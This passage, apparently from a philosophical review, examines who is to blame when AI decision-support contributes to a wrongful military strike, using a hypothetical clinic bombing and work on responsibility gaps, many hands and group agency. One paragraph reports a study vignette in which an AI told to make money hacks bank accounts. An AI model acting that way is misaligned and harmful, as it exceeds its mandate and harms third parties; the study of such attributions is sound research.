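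Danaher sets military cases aside and says that remotely piloted drones create no such gap because people control them. But his standard of blame suggests how a gap could arise after an approved strike. He thinks retribution is appropriate for harm caused intentionally, recklessly or through gross negligence, but not through ordinary carelessness. Suppose the keeper, the analyst and the lawyer were each slightly careless. By his standard, no one would then deserve a punishment that matches the deaths of fourteen people. The analyst would be an easy scapegoat because the date was one click away.

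A strict retributivist would reply that nothing has gone wrong if everyone who deserves punishment receives it. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, connect this kind of disagreement to an older one about the place of reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude, in a theory of responsibility. The families' resentment may be evidence that someone is responsible, or only a sign of how much they have lost.

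### Whether a just killing needs a responsible person

Sparrow's first premise is a moral one and is not part of the law. The legal rules on targeting presuppose that someone plans and decides on attacks, but not that someone is to blame for every civilian death. Sparrow argues that respect for enemies as persons requires someone to take responsibility for the decision to kill them, and that otherwise we treat them "like vermin". He also argues that the rules of war must apply to someone and that prosecutors need someone to charge.

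The conclusions these arguments support depend on what "responsible" means. If it means blameworthy, the premise is too strong, because every reasonable mistake would count against the justice of a war. If it means answerable, the premise is more plausible, and a chain that ends with a human approver seems to satisfy it. But Sparrow says that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were. Although an army can easily name the approver, someone who accepted a score without understanding or checking it can give little reason for the decision.

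Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, doubt that killing by machine will continue to seem disrespectful. They argue that convention partly determines what counts as an insult, and that armies now use artillery without anyone thinking it especially disrespectful. This may answer the charge of insult, but it does less for the relatives, because people getting used to targeting software would not tell them why their family died.

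### A tolerable rate of error

Simpson and Müller also argue, by comparison with bridges, that some blameless killings can be morally acceptable. Engineers build a bridge to withstand certain loads and weather, and officials inspect it. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, the deaths may be nobody's fault, because making the bridge stronger would have taken resources from better uses. Simpson and Müller call the reliability that morality requires of a system its tolerance level. If the regulator sets this level properly and the engineers and users meet it, no one is to blame for the remaining failures, though someone may still owe compensation.

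Civilians in a war zone, unlike drivers on a bridge, have not agreed to the risk. Simpson and Müller therefore ask how the risk is distributed, as well as how many people die. They take policies E and F below from the philosopher James Lenman and add G. All three concern 20 million people.

| Policy | Each person's risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
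| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than Policy E, but it benefits everyone else by making a million people five times less safe than they were. Policy G makes everyone safer, though some gain more than others. Simpson and Müller think that autonomous weapons could resemble G by removing the risk to the soldiers they replace and reducing the risk to enemy civilians. They require that civilians face less risk than they would from an all-human force, and that this risk be as low as is technologically feasible. They conclude that states should regulate such weapons instead of banning them.

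Both conditions are demanding in decision support. A lower error rate per target is not enough if the software also leads to more attacks. An army that strikes 100 targets a month and misidentifies 10 per cent of them makes 10 mistakes. If software halves the error rate but raises the number of strikes to 1,000, the army makes 50. The second condition would also rule out lowering the score for membership because commanders want more targets, as Lavender's users reportedly did. In the clinic case, showing the review date on the summary screen would have taken almost no effort. The risk was therefore higher than it had to be, and Simpson and Müller's test suggests that someone was at fault.

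Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that the argument assumes what it needs to prove. Engineers know how to set a reasonable standard for a bridge, but the dispute is about whether anyone can set one for unpredictable software that many parties influence. They also object to leaving the standard to technical experts, who may sincerely believe they did all that anyone could expect. They point out that courts judging medical negligence have moved away from relying solely on doctors' opinions of what was reasonable.

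Matthias raises the related objection that a good average record does not rule out error in a particular case, and so cannot settle who is responsible for that error. Simpson and Müller can accept that errors may still occur, because they never promise that each case will go well. A more practical difficulty is that an army must count its mistakes to show that it meets a tolerance level.

### Whether some gaps are welcome

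Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further and argues that some gaps are good to have. Some moral choices are tragic, in that every option sacrifices something important, and the person who chooses carries a heavy burden. People sometimes cope by passing the choice to someone else, who then bears the burden. A machine could take on that burden without suffering, but only if we accept that no one is fully responsible for the result. In a response on Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, a scholar who had argued for closing accountability gaps welcomed the challenge and observed that Danaher is concerned more with moral responsibility than with legal liability.

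Commanders do face tragic choices, for example when attacking a rocket launcher would endanger a family and leaving it alone would endanger a town. A decision support system would relieve them of such a choice only if they stopped making it themselves. The strike on the clinic was not a tragic choice, because killing the patients served no important value and anyone who had known the building was a clinic would have known not to strike it.

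## The view that the commander who approves a strike answers for it

Armed forces often deny that AI leaves a responsibility gap, on the grounds that a commander answers for every strike, whatever software helped to find the target. Some military ethicists and philosophers agree, but they differ on which commander is responsible and in what sense.

### The official position

In spring 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, told a Senate committee that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal ones. Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, also quotes a Pentagon official who said that "the human operator and the chain of command" are responsible for using AI tools lawfully. Unlike Hegseth, who was talking about who decides, the official addressed responsibility, but ruled out only the software without saying which person is responsible.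 In the clinic case, the official's statement would be equally true whether the fault lay with the analyst, the commander or a general who had never heard of the building.

The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but does not specify what levels are appropriate. Gary Corn, a former senior lawyer on the staff of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, described a more exact test. He told Lyngaas that investigators of the Minab school strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on the output of any AI system involved. Under that test, a commander is not at fault merely for being in command. A commander who had no reason to doubt the record of the signals post might pass, but one who had already found several outdated entries that week would not.

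This view concerns moral and professional responsibility. Command responsibility in criminal law, which covers a superior's failure to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes, has stricter conditions.

### Machine output as moral cover

Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* gives the military ethicist's version of the argument. Filler holds that any accountability gap results from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice, and that the technology does not make one inevitable. Armies choose, for example, whether to field a system before they understand its limits, and how much time to give officers to question its output.

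Filler sees a more serious danger that leaders will use the machine as an excuse. Confidence scores and validation steps can let them feel that a procedure authorised a killing and that they did not choose it. Filler calls this a "moral car wash". In a review of psychological research on people's moral dealings with machines, Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff likewise observe that people can use machines to disguise or whitewash questionable conduct. On this view, a commander who accepts a recommendation without questioning it acts wrongly even if the target turns out to be lawful.

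Filler compares the commander to a US Navy captain who is asleep when the ship collides with another through negligence. The navy relieves the captain of command anyway, because a captain has to build a crew that acts responsibly without constant supervision. The comparison fits a commander who trained the staff and set their procedures better than it fits an officer who joined a targeting cell last week and found the software already running. Losing a command is also a professional consequence, which a navy can impose without deciding how much blame the captain deserves.

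Filler would also require commanders to understand how and why a system produces its recommendations, and when it is reliable, before they rely on it. Few people could understand how and why a large neural network produces its recommendations. Knowing when it is reliable is a more realistic requirement, since a commander can learn from test results that a system does badly with old records or unfamiliar terrain. Filler doesn't think commanders avoid blame by avoiding AI, because someone who rejects a more accurate system in favour of a familiar one accepts deaths that the system could have prevented.

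### Tools, carelessness and risk

This view rests largely on the idea that software is a tool. Filler points out that an algorithm, like a rifle, has no intentions, so the intention behind an attack belongs to the person who orders it. Filler also compares trusting an algorithm without question to ordering artillery fire based on an unverified report. The report is the closer comparison, because a decision support system supplies much of what the commander believes about the target, while a rifle doesn't affect what the shooter believes. The tool argument shows that the commander had control over the attack, but it doesn't settle whether the commander's ignorance about the target was excusable.

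In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) answers that ignorance resulting from carelessness is no excuse. In his example, an engineer makes no effort to identify the risks of a self-driving vehicle that she can neither control nor predict, then sends it out, and it injures bystanders. She is to blame because she should have taken more care, and the vehicle's autonomy doesn't change that. Königs concludes that a gap can arise only where nobody was careless or malicious. He doesn't deny that such cases might exist, but he challenges those who believe in responsibility gaps to say exactly when they occur.

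Danaher's view that ordinary carelessness does not deserve retribution does not answer this challenge. As Königs notes, if negligence is never blameworthy, the machine's autonomy is not the reason no one is to blame. But Königs sets aside the problem of many hands, which is the main difficulty in the clinic case. His engineer designs, builds and operates the vehicle alone, whereas six people handled the clinic file, and each might have been careful enough for their own part of the job.

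According to Johannes Himmelreich, a person controls an outcome if there is an order they could give such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if they gave it and would not occur if they didn't. Suppose a commander sends an autonomous drone to patrol a region, and it bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The commander controlled whether there was any risk of such a bombing, but not whether those particular soldiers died, since under slightly different conditions the drone might have bombed others or nobody. Himmelreich compares the commander to someone who starts a machine that randomly kills one of two captives. That person doesn't control which captive dies, but is still responsible.

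The drone's commander is therefore answerable for taking the risk. Whether the commander is also to blame depends on further facts, such as recklessness. Himmelreich gives the example of a mountain rescue in which the climber and a ranger both die. The person who ordered the attempt has to answer for it, and may owe the families an apology, even if ordering it was right.

A commander who approves each strike meets the control condition more easily, and the knowledge condition is also easier to meet if commanders can answer for taking a risk. If Lavender's ratings were right nine times in ten, as the Israeli army reportedly found in its sample, an officer who approved 40 names in a day should have expected about four to be wrong. If errors are independent, the chance that all 40 were right is 0.9 to the 40th power, or about 1.5 per cent, so an officer who knew the error rate could have foreseen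 mistakes.

Daniel Tigard rejects the idea of a responsibility gap more completely. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* presents moral responsibility as a flexible process that can include new technological entities. The paper supports the Pentagon's position less than its title suggests, because Tigard does not limit responsibility to people.

The three philosophers would therefore disagree about the clinic strike if everyone had taken reasonable care. Himmelreich would still ask the commander to answer for the risk. Tigard would look for ways to extend the practice of holding people responsible so that it covers the software. Königs would accept that there might be nobody to blame, but would not find this very troubling. He argues that careless people would remain open to blame and punishment, so armies would still have a reason to take care, and that an attack can satisfy distinction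 and proportionality even if no one is responsible for it. He answers the complaint that such deaths show disrespect by arguing that an army can express respect in other ways, such as with monuments or a minute's silence, and above all by avoiding civilian deaths.

### Tracing blame to an earlier decision

Most people blame a drunk driver for a crash even if the driver was too drunk to avoid it. They trace the blame to the driver's sober decision to drink before driving. The philosopher Holly Smith called such an earlier act a "benighting act" if it leaves the person ignorant later. For example, a doctor might stop reading medical journals and then prescribe a treatment that others know to be harmful.

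In the clinic case, the commander approved the strike without knowing what the building was. Suppose that a month earlier the same commander had adopted the software, allowed five minutes for each nomination and accepted the summary screen unchanged. Suppose also that a staff officer had warned that many database entries had gone years without review. The commander could have asked the developer to display the review date, or told analysts to open the full record for any building in a town. By doing neither, the commander made the later ignorance likely. The approval itself may have been reasonable given what the file showed, but the commander is to blame for it because of the earlier decision to set that procedure.

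This works only if the earlier decision was the commander's own, there was a real alternative, and the danger was foreseeable. The last condition is the hardest to define. A sensible standard is whether the commander could have foreseen this kind of failure and prevented it through reasonable measures. Requiring only that the commander foresee that mistakes happen would make every commander who relied on intelligence to blame for every error in it, while requiring the commander to foresee an attack on this clinic would mean that nobody was ever to blame. The staff officer's warning about old entries meets the standard. If the developer had falsely assured the commander that the software screened out old entries, and the commander had no reason to doubt it, the blame would shift to the developer.

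A headquarters might instead order the officer to use the system, say that it has passed its tests, and allow 20 seconds for each case. Tracing would then reveal no careless decision by the officer, because other people chose the software and the pace. Even the number of staff can determine how carefully anyone reviews a target. If there are a thousand targets a day, twenty approvers on twelve-hour shifts have about 14 minutes for each, while two have less than a minute and a half. Whoever decided to assign only two approvers is mainly to blame for the resulting mistakes.

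Seumas Miller, writing about autonomous weapons, assigns responsibility to the leaders who deploy a system despite its known risks. The Pentagon official's phrase "chain of command" is broad enough to include them. But when people hear that the commander is responsible, they usually think of the person who approved the strike, who is not the commander responsible in this version of the case.

The order doesn't excuse the officer indefinitely. After a week of approvals, the officer may have seen the system mark civil defence workers as fighters, an error that one of Abraham's sources said its training data made possible. An officer who knows this and keeps approving names at the same speed without reporting the problem is to blame for that conduct, and the blame doesn't need to be traced to anything earlier. How far the officer is to blame depends largely on whether they could report the problem,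 ask for more time or decline a doubtful case, and on the consequences of doing so.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares the human operators of automated systems to a car's crumple zone, the part of the body that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that operators can absorb the blame when something fails, which protects the system and the organisations behind it, even though the operators had little control over what happened.

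One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and the reactor began to lose cooling water. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but the light showed only whether the valve had received the signal to open or close. They cut back the emergency water supply, and part of the core melted. The presidential commission that investigated named inappropriate operator action as the major factor in making the incident serious. It attributed that action to poor training, unclear procedures, the design of the control room and a failure to learn from earlier incidents. According to Elish, public blame still fell on the operators.

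The commander in the clinic case was in a similar position, because the summary screen did not show the age of the record. If the army dismissed the commander and kept the screen, it would punish someone without fixing the cause. The promise that a human is always responsible could even make this more likely, because investigators may stop looking for causes once they have identified that person.

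Filler largely accepts the danger. He describes senior leaders who plead insufficient knowledge or control, so that accountability falls mostly on people at the bottom of the hierarchy. He argues that responsibility should follow authority, so developers should answer for design limits they could foresee, operators for how they use the system, and commanders for authorising it. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies*, a policy brief from the Canadian research institute CIGI, similarly considers the decision to launch a weapon alongside all the decisions that led up to it. These replies protect the approver from taking all the blame, but they give up the simple claim that the approver answers for the strike.

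Another reply is that Elish's objection applies only to people with little control. An officer who had an hour, a full file and the authority to refuse is not in a crumple zone. At Minab, much would depend on whether the approver never learned of the warnings or was among the officials who reportedly bypassed them.

One might also separate answering for a strike from being to blame for it. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* argues that people cannot make themselves blameworthy by saying so, but accepts that they can make themselves answerable. A commander could thus promise to explain every strike to the families of those killed and to Parliament or Congress. If the commander had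 20 seconds and a score to go on, though, an honest explanation would mostly concern decisions made by others.

### Whom people blame

Elish's objection is partly a prediction about how people assign blame, and psychologists have tested related questions. Bertram Malle and colleagues ran three surveys for *AI in the Sky* (2019). Respondents read about a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI agent deciding whether to strike a terrorist compound. Striking put a child's life at risk, and cancelling the strike risked a terrorist attack. Seventy-two per cent were comfortable making moral judgements about the AI. Most thought the agent should launch the missile, whether it was a person or a machine, but they blamed people and machines differently. Malle and colleagues suggest that respondents saw the human pilot as part of a military structure that could justify the decision, and were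 less ready to see a machine that way. Malle and Scheutz again report that people impose the same norms on humans and machines in their later review of this research, *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* (2021).

In those surveys the machine made the decision. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) is closer to decision support, though its setting is a bank. Participants read about a team of either a person and an AI or two people. The team had caused harm while processing loans, for instance by discriminating against applicants, and it was unclear which member was at fault. Participants then rated one human member's responsibility from 0 to 100.

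| Study | Participants | Whose responsibility | With an AI teammate | With a human teammate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Their own | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2, serious harm | 602 in both parts | Someone else's | 65.6 | 51.4 |
| 2, minor harm | | Someone else's | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3 | 296 | Their own | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4 | 601 in both parts | Someone else's | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| 4 | | Their own | 55.6 | 45.3 |

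Participants assigned more responsibility to the human than to the AI in every comparison, even when they were rating themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues found that this was because people saw the AI as less autonomous, working within limits set by others. This fits Elish's prediction well, since nothing in the story showed that the human had done anything wrong. However, the participants were judging imaginary bank staff, and the researchers had not registered their predictions in advance.

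People sometimes blame the machine more than the human. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 participants judged a scenario where a user told an AI to make money and it did so by hacking bank accounts. Participants blamed the AI more than the user and rated it as better able to foresee the outcome, by 67.9 to 38.1. The user had not asked for or approved a crime, whereas a commander who approves a strike sees the target beforehand. Research on cars is also mixed. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites one experiment in which people blamed an automated driver less than a human when both had erred, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more.

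In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants could punish people who had acted selfishly after receiving advice. They punished about equally whether the advice came from an AI or a human, but held human advisers more responsible than AI advisers. If people judge military decisions the same way, a commander who approves a strike could expect no more leniency for following software than for following an analyst, and the software would be held less responsible than the analyst.

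Operators' own sense of responsibility depends on having a choice. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, with up to seven seconds to choose a response. An AI left them six, four, two or one of six possible actions, though they could always reject them all. In the last emergency the drone crashed whatever they did. People with one option felt less responsible than everyone else, but those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. Participants rejected every option in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. The researchers think this was probably because doing nothing could not save the drone. They call this a pseudo-choice and warn that designers may be tempted to offer such choices so that a human appears to be in charge. Unlike the drone overseers, an officer who could reject the strike could have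 saved the people in the clinic by doing nothing.

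## The view that responsibility lies with the organisation

If an approver's honest explanation of a strike would mostly concern other people's decisions, it makes sense to ask whether the organisation they all work for is responsible. An army decides how many reviewers to employ, how often staff check old records and which software to buy. Philosophers and political theorists disagreed about blaming organisations long before armies used AI, and much of their debate concerned government offices and companies.

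### Many hands

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, named the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, he wrote, that "it is difficult even in principle to identify who is morally responsible". People tend to respond by holding either the most senior person responsible for everything or the whole body responsible together. Thompson thought both responses distort responsibility. A minister who "takes full responsibility" often suffers nothing for it, and blaming everyone together treats an official who protested the same as one who pushed the decision through.

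Thompson himself concluded that we can still judge officials individually. He applies the usual conditions of control and knowledge to each official who helped to cause the outcome. The main task is then to test excuses, and *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson 2017) examines several that could come up after the strike on the clinic.

The launch crew might say that if they had refused, another crew would have fired. Thompson answers that this excuse would clear the replacement crew too, and so on until no one was responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome when no other sufficient act was present. The commander might plead ignorance, but Thompson thinks superiors are responsible if they should have known that mistakes of this kind were probable. The analyst might say that five minutes for each nomination left no choice. Thompson thinks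 officials who say "I had no choice" usually mean that they did not choose the range of options. The analyst did not set the time limit but could still have opened the full record, or told the lawyer that nobody had.

Thompson accepts that even when investigators use this method to give each person a fair share of blame, the total can seem far too small for the harm. Danaher similarly fears that no one will deserve a punishment that matches the harm. However, it isn't obvious that blame should match harm. A driver who glances at a phone and kills ten people was no more careless than one who glances at a phone on an empty road.

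Ibo van de Poel and colleagues define the problem more narrowly in their book *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. For them, it occurs when a collective is responsible for an outcome but "none of the individuals can reasonably be held morally responsible". Suppose the analyst saw the date and ignored it, but investigators can't work out which of several analysts handled the file. Thompson would recognise the difficulty of finding the right person. Under the narrower definition, this is not a problem of many hands, because one individual is in fact to blame.

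### Four barriers in computing

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in 1996 that computers were eroding accountability, and she described four barriers to it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revisits them for machine learning. All four could appear in the clinic case.

The first is the problem of many hands. The clinic story has a single developer, but a real summary screen would involve designers, programmers, testers and the officials who wrote the requirements. If it used machine learning, it would also involve the people who collected and labelled the training data.

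Another barrier is the habit of treating bugs as inevitable and therefore nobody's fault. The missing review date was not a bug, since the screen worked as its developer intended, but the army could still blame the deaths on the kind of software error that every system has. A supplier of a machine learning system can make a similar excuse by truthfully pointing out that every classifier makes mistakes, but people still decide what error rate to accept and what checks to add because of it.

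Nissenbaum also warned that people use the computer as a scapegoat, as if it were a moral agent. The commander would do this by blaming the software's ranking for the strike, the kind of excuse Filler feared.

The last barrier is ownership without liability, where companies claim ownership rights over their software but accept no responsibility for the damage it causes. The supplier in the clinic case might treat its ranking method as a trade secret, while its contract leaves the army liable for any error. An inquiry can by itself reject bad excuses about bugs or blame-shifting, but it would need legal powers or a better contract to overcome this barrier.

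### How a group can approve what most of its members reject

Some philosophers think that blame can attach to an organisation as well as to its members. List (2019) defends this view in *Group Responsibility*, building on earlier work with Philip Pettit. In his account, an agent represents how things are, has goals, and acts on those goals in light of its representations. He argues that a company, court or state can meet these conditions, though a crowd of pedestrians cannot. A group's judgement can differ from what most of its members think, which counts against the philosopher Anthony Quinton's view that describing groups this way is only metaphor and that a group's beliefs are really those of its members.

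Suppose three reviewers must decide whether a strike may go ahead. They agree that it may only if the site is military and the expected civilian harm is proportionate, but they disagree about the facts.

| Reviewer | Is the site military? | Is the harm proportionate? | May the strike go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

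If the reviewers vote separately on whether the site is military and whether the harm is proportionate, and let those answers decide the matter, each point passes by two votes to one and the strike is approved. If they vote directly on the strike, it fails by two votes to one. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, Pettit asks which of these procedures a group that wants to reason together should follow. The group can't adopt the majority view on every question, because it would then hold that the site is military, that the harm is proportionate, and that a strike meeting both conditions may not go ahead.

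A group that votes point by point keeps its judgements consistent, but it can approve a strike that most of its members think is wrong. List and Pettit take cases like this as evidence that the judgements of an organised group are more than a summary of what its members believe. Others doubt that groups are agents at all. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) contrasts List and Pettit's theory with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research on how individuals come to share intentions.

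Suppose the site turns out to be the clinic. Reviewer C was right about the building but was outvoted. Reviewers A and B were wrong, but whether they are to blame depends on the evidence they had and how carefully they examined it. If both relied reasonably on the file, none of the three did anything wrong in answering the questions.

Even then, the voting rule deserves criticism. An attack on a civilian building is unlawful however few people it would harm, so a serious doubt about whether a building is civilian should not be dropped because two colleagues disagree. Whoever wrote the rule, or left it in place after seeing what it could do, is a better candidate for blame than C. Military doctrine usually leaves the decision to a commander instead of a vote, but a doubt could be lost in a similar way if the commander received a form with a tick beside each question and no note of who had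 objected.

### When no one is responsible

In the example above, at least reviewer A wanted the strike. The case is harder if the reviewers also vote on whether the planners have taken all feasible precautions, and each reviewer answers no to a different question and yes to the other two. Every question then passes by two votes to one, so the strike goes ahead although all three reviewers oppose it. Pettit argues that nobody can hold a group's members responsible in such a case, because they all opposed the result. Philosophers call this a responsibility void.

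Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, consider such conclusions "too quick". To be responsible for an outcome, they argue, a person must be capable of acting intentionally and telling right from wrong, must have contributed causally to the outcome, and must have had a reasonable opportunity to avoid contributing.

Under their test, an action contributes causally to an outcome if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce that outcome. For example, suppose a panel of three reviewers can stop a strike only if two of them object, and all three let it pass. No reviewer could have stopped the strike alone. But any two passes were enough to let it through, and each reviewer's pass was a necessary part of such a pair, so all three contributed. A reviewer who had objected and been outvoted would not have contributed in this way.

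In the vote on three questions, each reviewer could have stopped the strike by answering no to one more question, despite believing the answer was yes. Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, regard such strategic voting as a reasonable option, so they find no responsibility void. If a moral rule forbids it, they call the result a normative void, because the rule creates it. Duijf and Van De Putte likewise say the dispute depends on whether voting untruthfully is an eligible option.

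It may be less reasonable to expect a targeting reviewer to give a false answer to prevent a strike than to expect a committee member to do so to prevent the appointment of a new colleague. A commander relies on each answer being true, and a false answer about one building could mislead the people who plan the next attack. It would be better for the reviewer to object openly to the strike as a whole. If the procedure doesn't allow this, the people responsible for it have taken away the reviewers' honest means of preventing the strike.

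Braham and van Hees also describe epistemic voids, which arise when everyone has a justified but false belief that leads them to give no probability to the truth. The clinic strike would qualify if all six people had good reason to be certain that the building was a signals post. But at least one of them, the keeper, knew that old entries are sometimes wrong.

Their example of a void outside committees is more troubling for armies. Two friends agree to meet but forget to settle where. One goes to a station and the other to a café, and neither has any way to make a missed meeting less likely. An analyst and targeting staff are in a similar position if the analyst records a correction in one system while the staff look in another, as reportedly happened before the Minab strike, and neither knows which system the other is using. But in an army, a third person usually has the authority to connect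 the two systems or tell everyone which one to use.

Braham and van Hees go on to prove a theorem about how institutions distribute responsibility. They consider three properties:

- No single person can force every possible outcome, whatever the others do. They call a person with that power a dictator.
- There is never a void, so someone is responsible for every feature of an outcome.
- Responsibility is uniform, so everyone who is responsible for some feature of the outcome is responsible for the same features.

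No decision procedure can guarantee all three. If an organisation wants to rule out voids without giving one person complete power, it must accept that different people will sometimes be responsible for different things. After the clinic strike, the keeper might be responsible for the outdated entry, the lawyer for advice that rested on one source, and the commander for the decision to attack.

A military commander who can only accept or reject what the staff put forward does not control every outcome, unlike the dictator in the theorem. The theorem therefore does not support the idea that such a commander alone answers for everything. The model also assumes that people have the relevant knowledge about the decision, which the commander in the clinic case lacked.

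### A degree of responsibility

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern propose a measure of how much an outcome depended on one contribution, which they call its degree of responsibility. The degree is 1/(k+1) if the contribution was a cause, where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on it, and 0 if it was not.

Suppose a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5. Any of the six supporters could have changed the result without anyone else switching, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins by 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before one more vote could decide the election, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6.

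The same formula applies to three reviewers who all let a strike pass.

| Rule for stopping the strike | Other changes needed (k) | Each reviewer's degree |
|---|---|---|
| Any one objection stops it | 0 | 1 |
| Two objections stop it | 1 | 1/2 |
| All three must object | 2 | 1/3 |

The reviewers may have behaved the same way in every row, whether they read the file carefully or not at all. Their degree of responsibility falls only because the army requires more objections to stop the strike. If that degree measured blame, an army could reduce everyone's blame by requiring more objections, without making civilians any safer.

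The earlier vote on two questions shows the difference more clearly. Reviewer C correctly said that the site was not military, but accepted that the harm would be proportionate. Changing that second answer would have stopped the strike, so C has degree 1, the same as the reviewers who were wrong about the building. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

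The result can also depend on how someone models the events. In one of their examples, Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. A simple model gives her a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because her throw would have made the difference only if Billy had not thrown. A more detailed model gives her a degree of 1, because it allows us to hold fixed the fact that Billy's stone did not hit the bottle. An investigator scoring a launch crew would face the same choice of model if a second crew had been standing by.

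Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, to take account of what a person believed. They imagine ten marksmen who fire at a prisoner, only one of them with live bullets, and none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but if each thinks all ten equally likely to have them, everyone's degree of blame is 1/10. In general, the degree of blame is the person's expected degree of responsibility:

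degree of blame = sum over possible situations of (probability of the situation × degree of responsibility in it)

Suppose the commander could have stopped the clinic strike alone and thought there was a 2 per cent chance that the building was civilian. The commander's degree of blame for killing civilians there is 0.02 × 1, or 0.02. If a careful commander would have known that one in five entries of that age was wrong, using that probability instead raises the figure to 0.2. Chockler and Halpern allow either calculation, and say that a court may care more about what someone should have known. The formula can't determine what the commander should have known, which is usually the point in dispute.

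Even this second number does not measure moral blame, because Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out a person's intentions and the alternatives they had. A commander who attacks a rocket launcher, certain that the attack will save a town but kill one civilian, could have a degree of blame of 1 for that death and still have acted rightly.

The degree of responsibility seems to describe part of how people judge group members. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research, reports experiments by Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado in which people played a group game that involved counting triangles. The formula predicted how participants assigned responsibility better than either a test of whether one person's answer had changed the result or a measure of how far off each person's count was. But miscounting triangles is different from ignoring a warning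 or killing someone, so the experiments are weak evidence of how people would judge a strike.

### Blaming armies and their suppliers

An army could be to blame for a strike in its own right if it meets the conditions for responsibility. List requires the two usual conditions, control and knowledge, but says reasonable access to the relevant information is enough to meet the second. He also requires the organisation to be able to make moral judgements about its choices and be guided by them.

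An army plausibly meets all three conditions. It has lawyers, rules about whom it may attack, and procedures for calling attacks off. In the clinic case it also had the review date in its database, and it controlled the staffing, the schedule of reviews and the time for each nomination. The army had both the knowledge that would have prevented the strike and the authority to act on it, though no individual did. This is enough for List, who requires only reasonable access to the information.

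List tentatively argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that some AI systems could bear responsibility, as companies can, but only if they meet certain conditions. A program that ranks buildings does not meet them, because it makes no judgement about whether attacking the buildings would be right.

List's main illustration is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that safety standards were very bad throughout the company, but no one faced legal responsibility on a scale that seemed to fit the disaster. List thinks that recognising the company as responsible could fill such a gap. He also warns against assuming that a group can fill every such gap. If a freak combination of movements causes a stampede and nobody behaved badly, blaming the pedestrians as a group would be implausible. Blaming the army for the clinic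 strike therefore requires both a bad result and a fault in how the army worked, such as leaving old entries unreviewed.

Suppliers make this harder because they are separate companies with their own owners and aims. Taylor (2021), in *Who Is Responsible for Killer Robots?*, applies the idea of group agency to autonomous weapons and considers the whole military-industrial complex, not just the army. According to *Who is Responsible for Killer Robots*, a reader's notes on the article, Taylor thinks we may hold a group responsible before it is fully an agent if doing so pushes it to become one. Parents do the same when they hold children responsible for acts the children do not yet fully understand.

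The comparison with children is weaker for a group of companies. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* points out that automated cars often come from complex networks with no clear hierarchy, so it is hard to settle in advance who is in command. Defence contractors might respond to collective blame by protecting themselves from one another with stricter contracts, instead of organising themselves better as a group. It would be simpler to judge each organisation on what it controlled. The supplier would answer for a screen that hid the review date, and the army for accepting the screen and for the state of its database.

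Many critics worry that blaming the organisation lets individuals escape blame. Thompson objects that if we hold only organisations responsible, we must treat all their members as equally blameworthy or excuse them all. His example is the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. It interviewed hundreds of people and produced a 567-page report, but declined to judge the individuals who had made the key decisions. One of its co-chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart". Thompson thinks the omission made the report a worse guide for future officials, who could not learn from it which decisions had been wrong.

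Wood (2024), replying to a later article by Taylor, doubts that armies often need a theory of collective responsibility. Wood argues that in almost all cases one or more people will clearly be responsible for deciding to deploy a military system and for the consequences. For a decision support system, that might be the general who approved its use, though a general who had received false assurances about the database would be answerable but not to blame.

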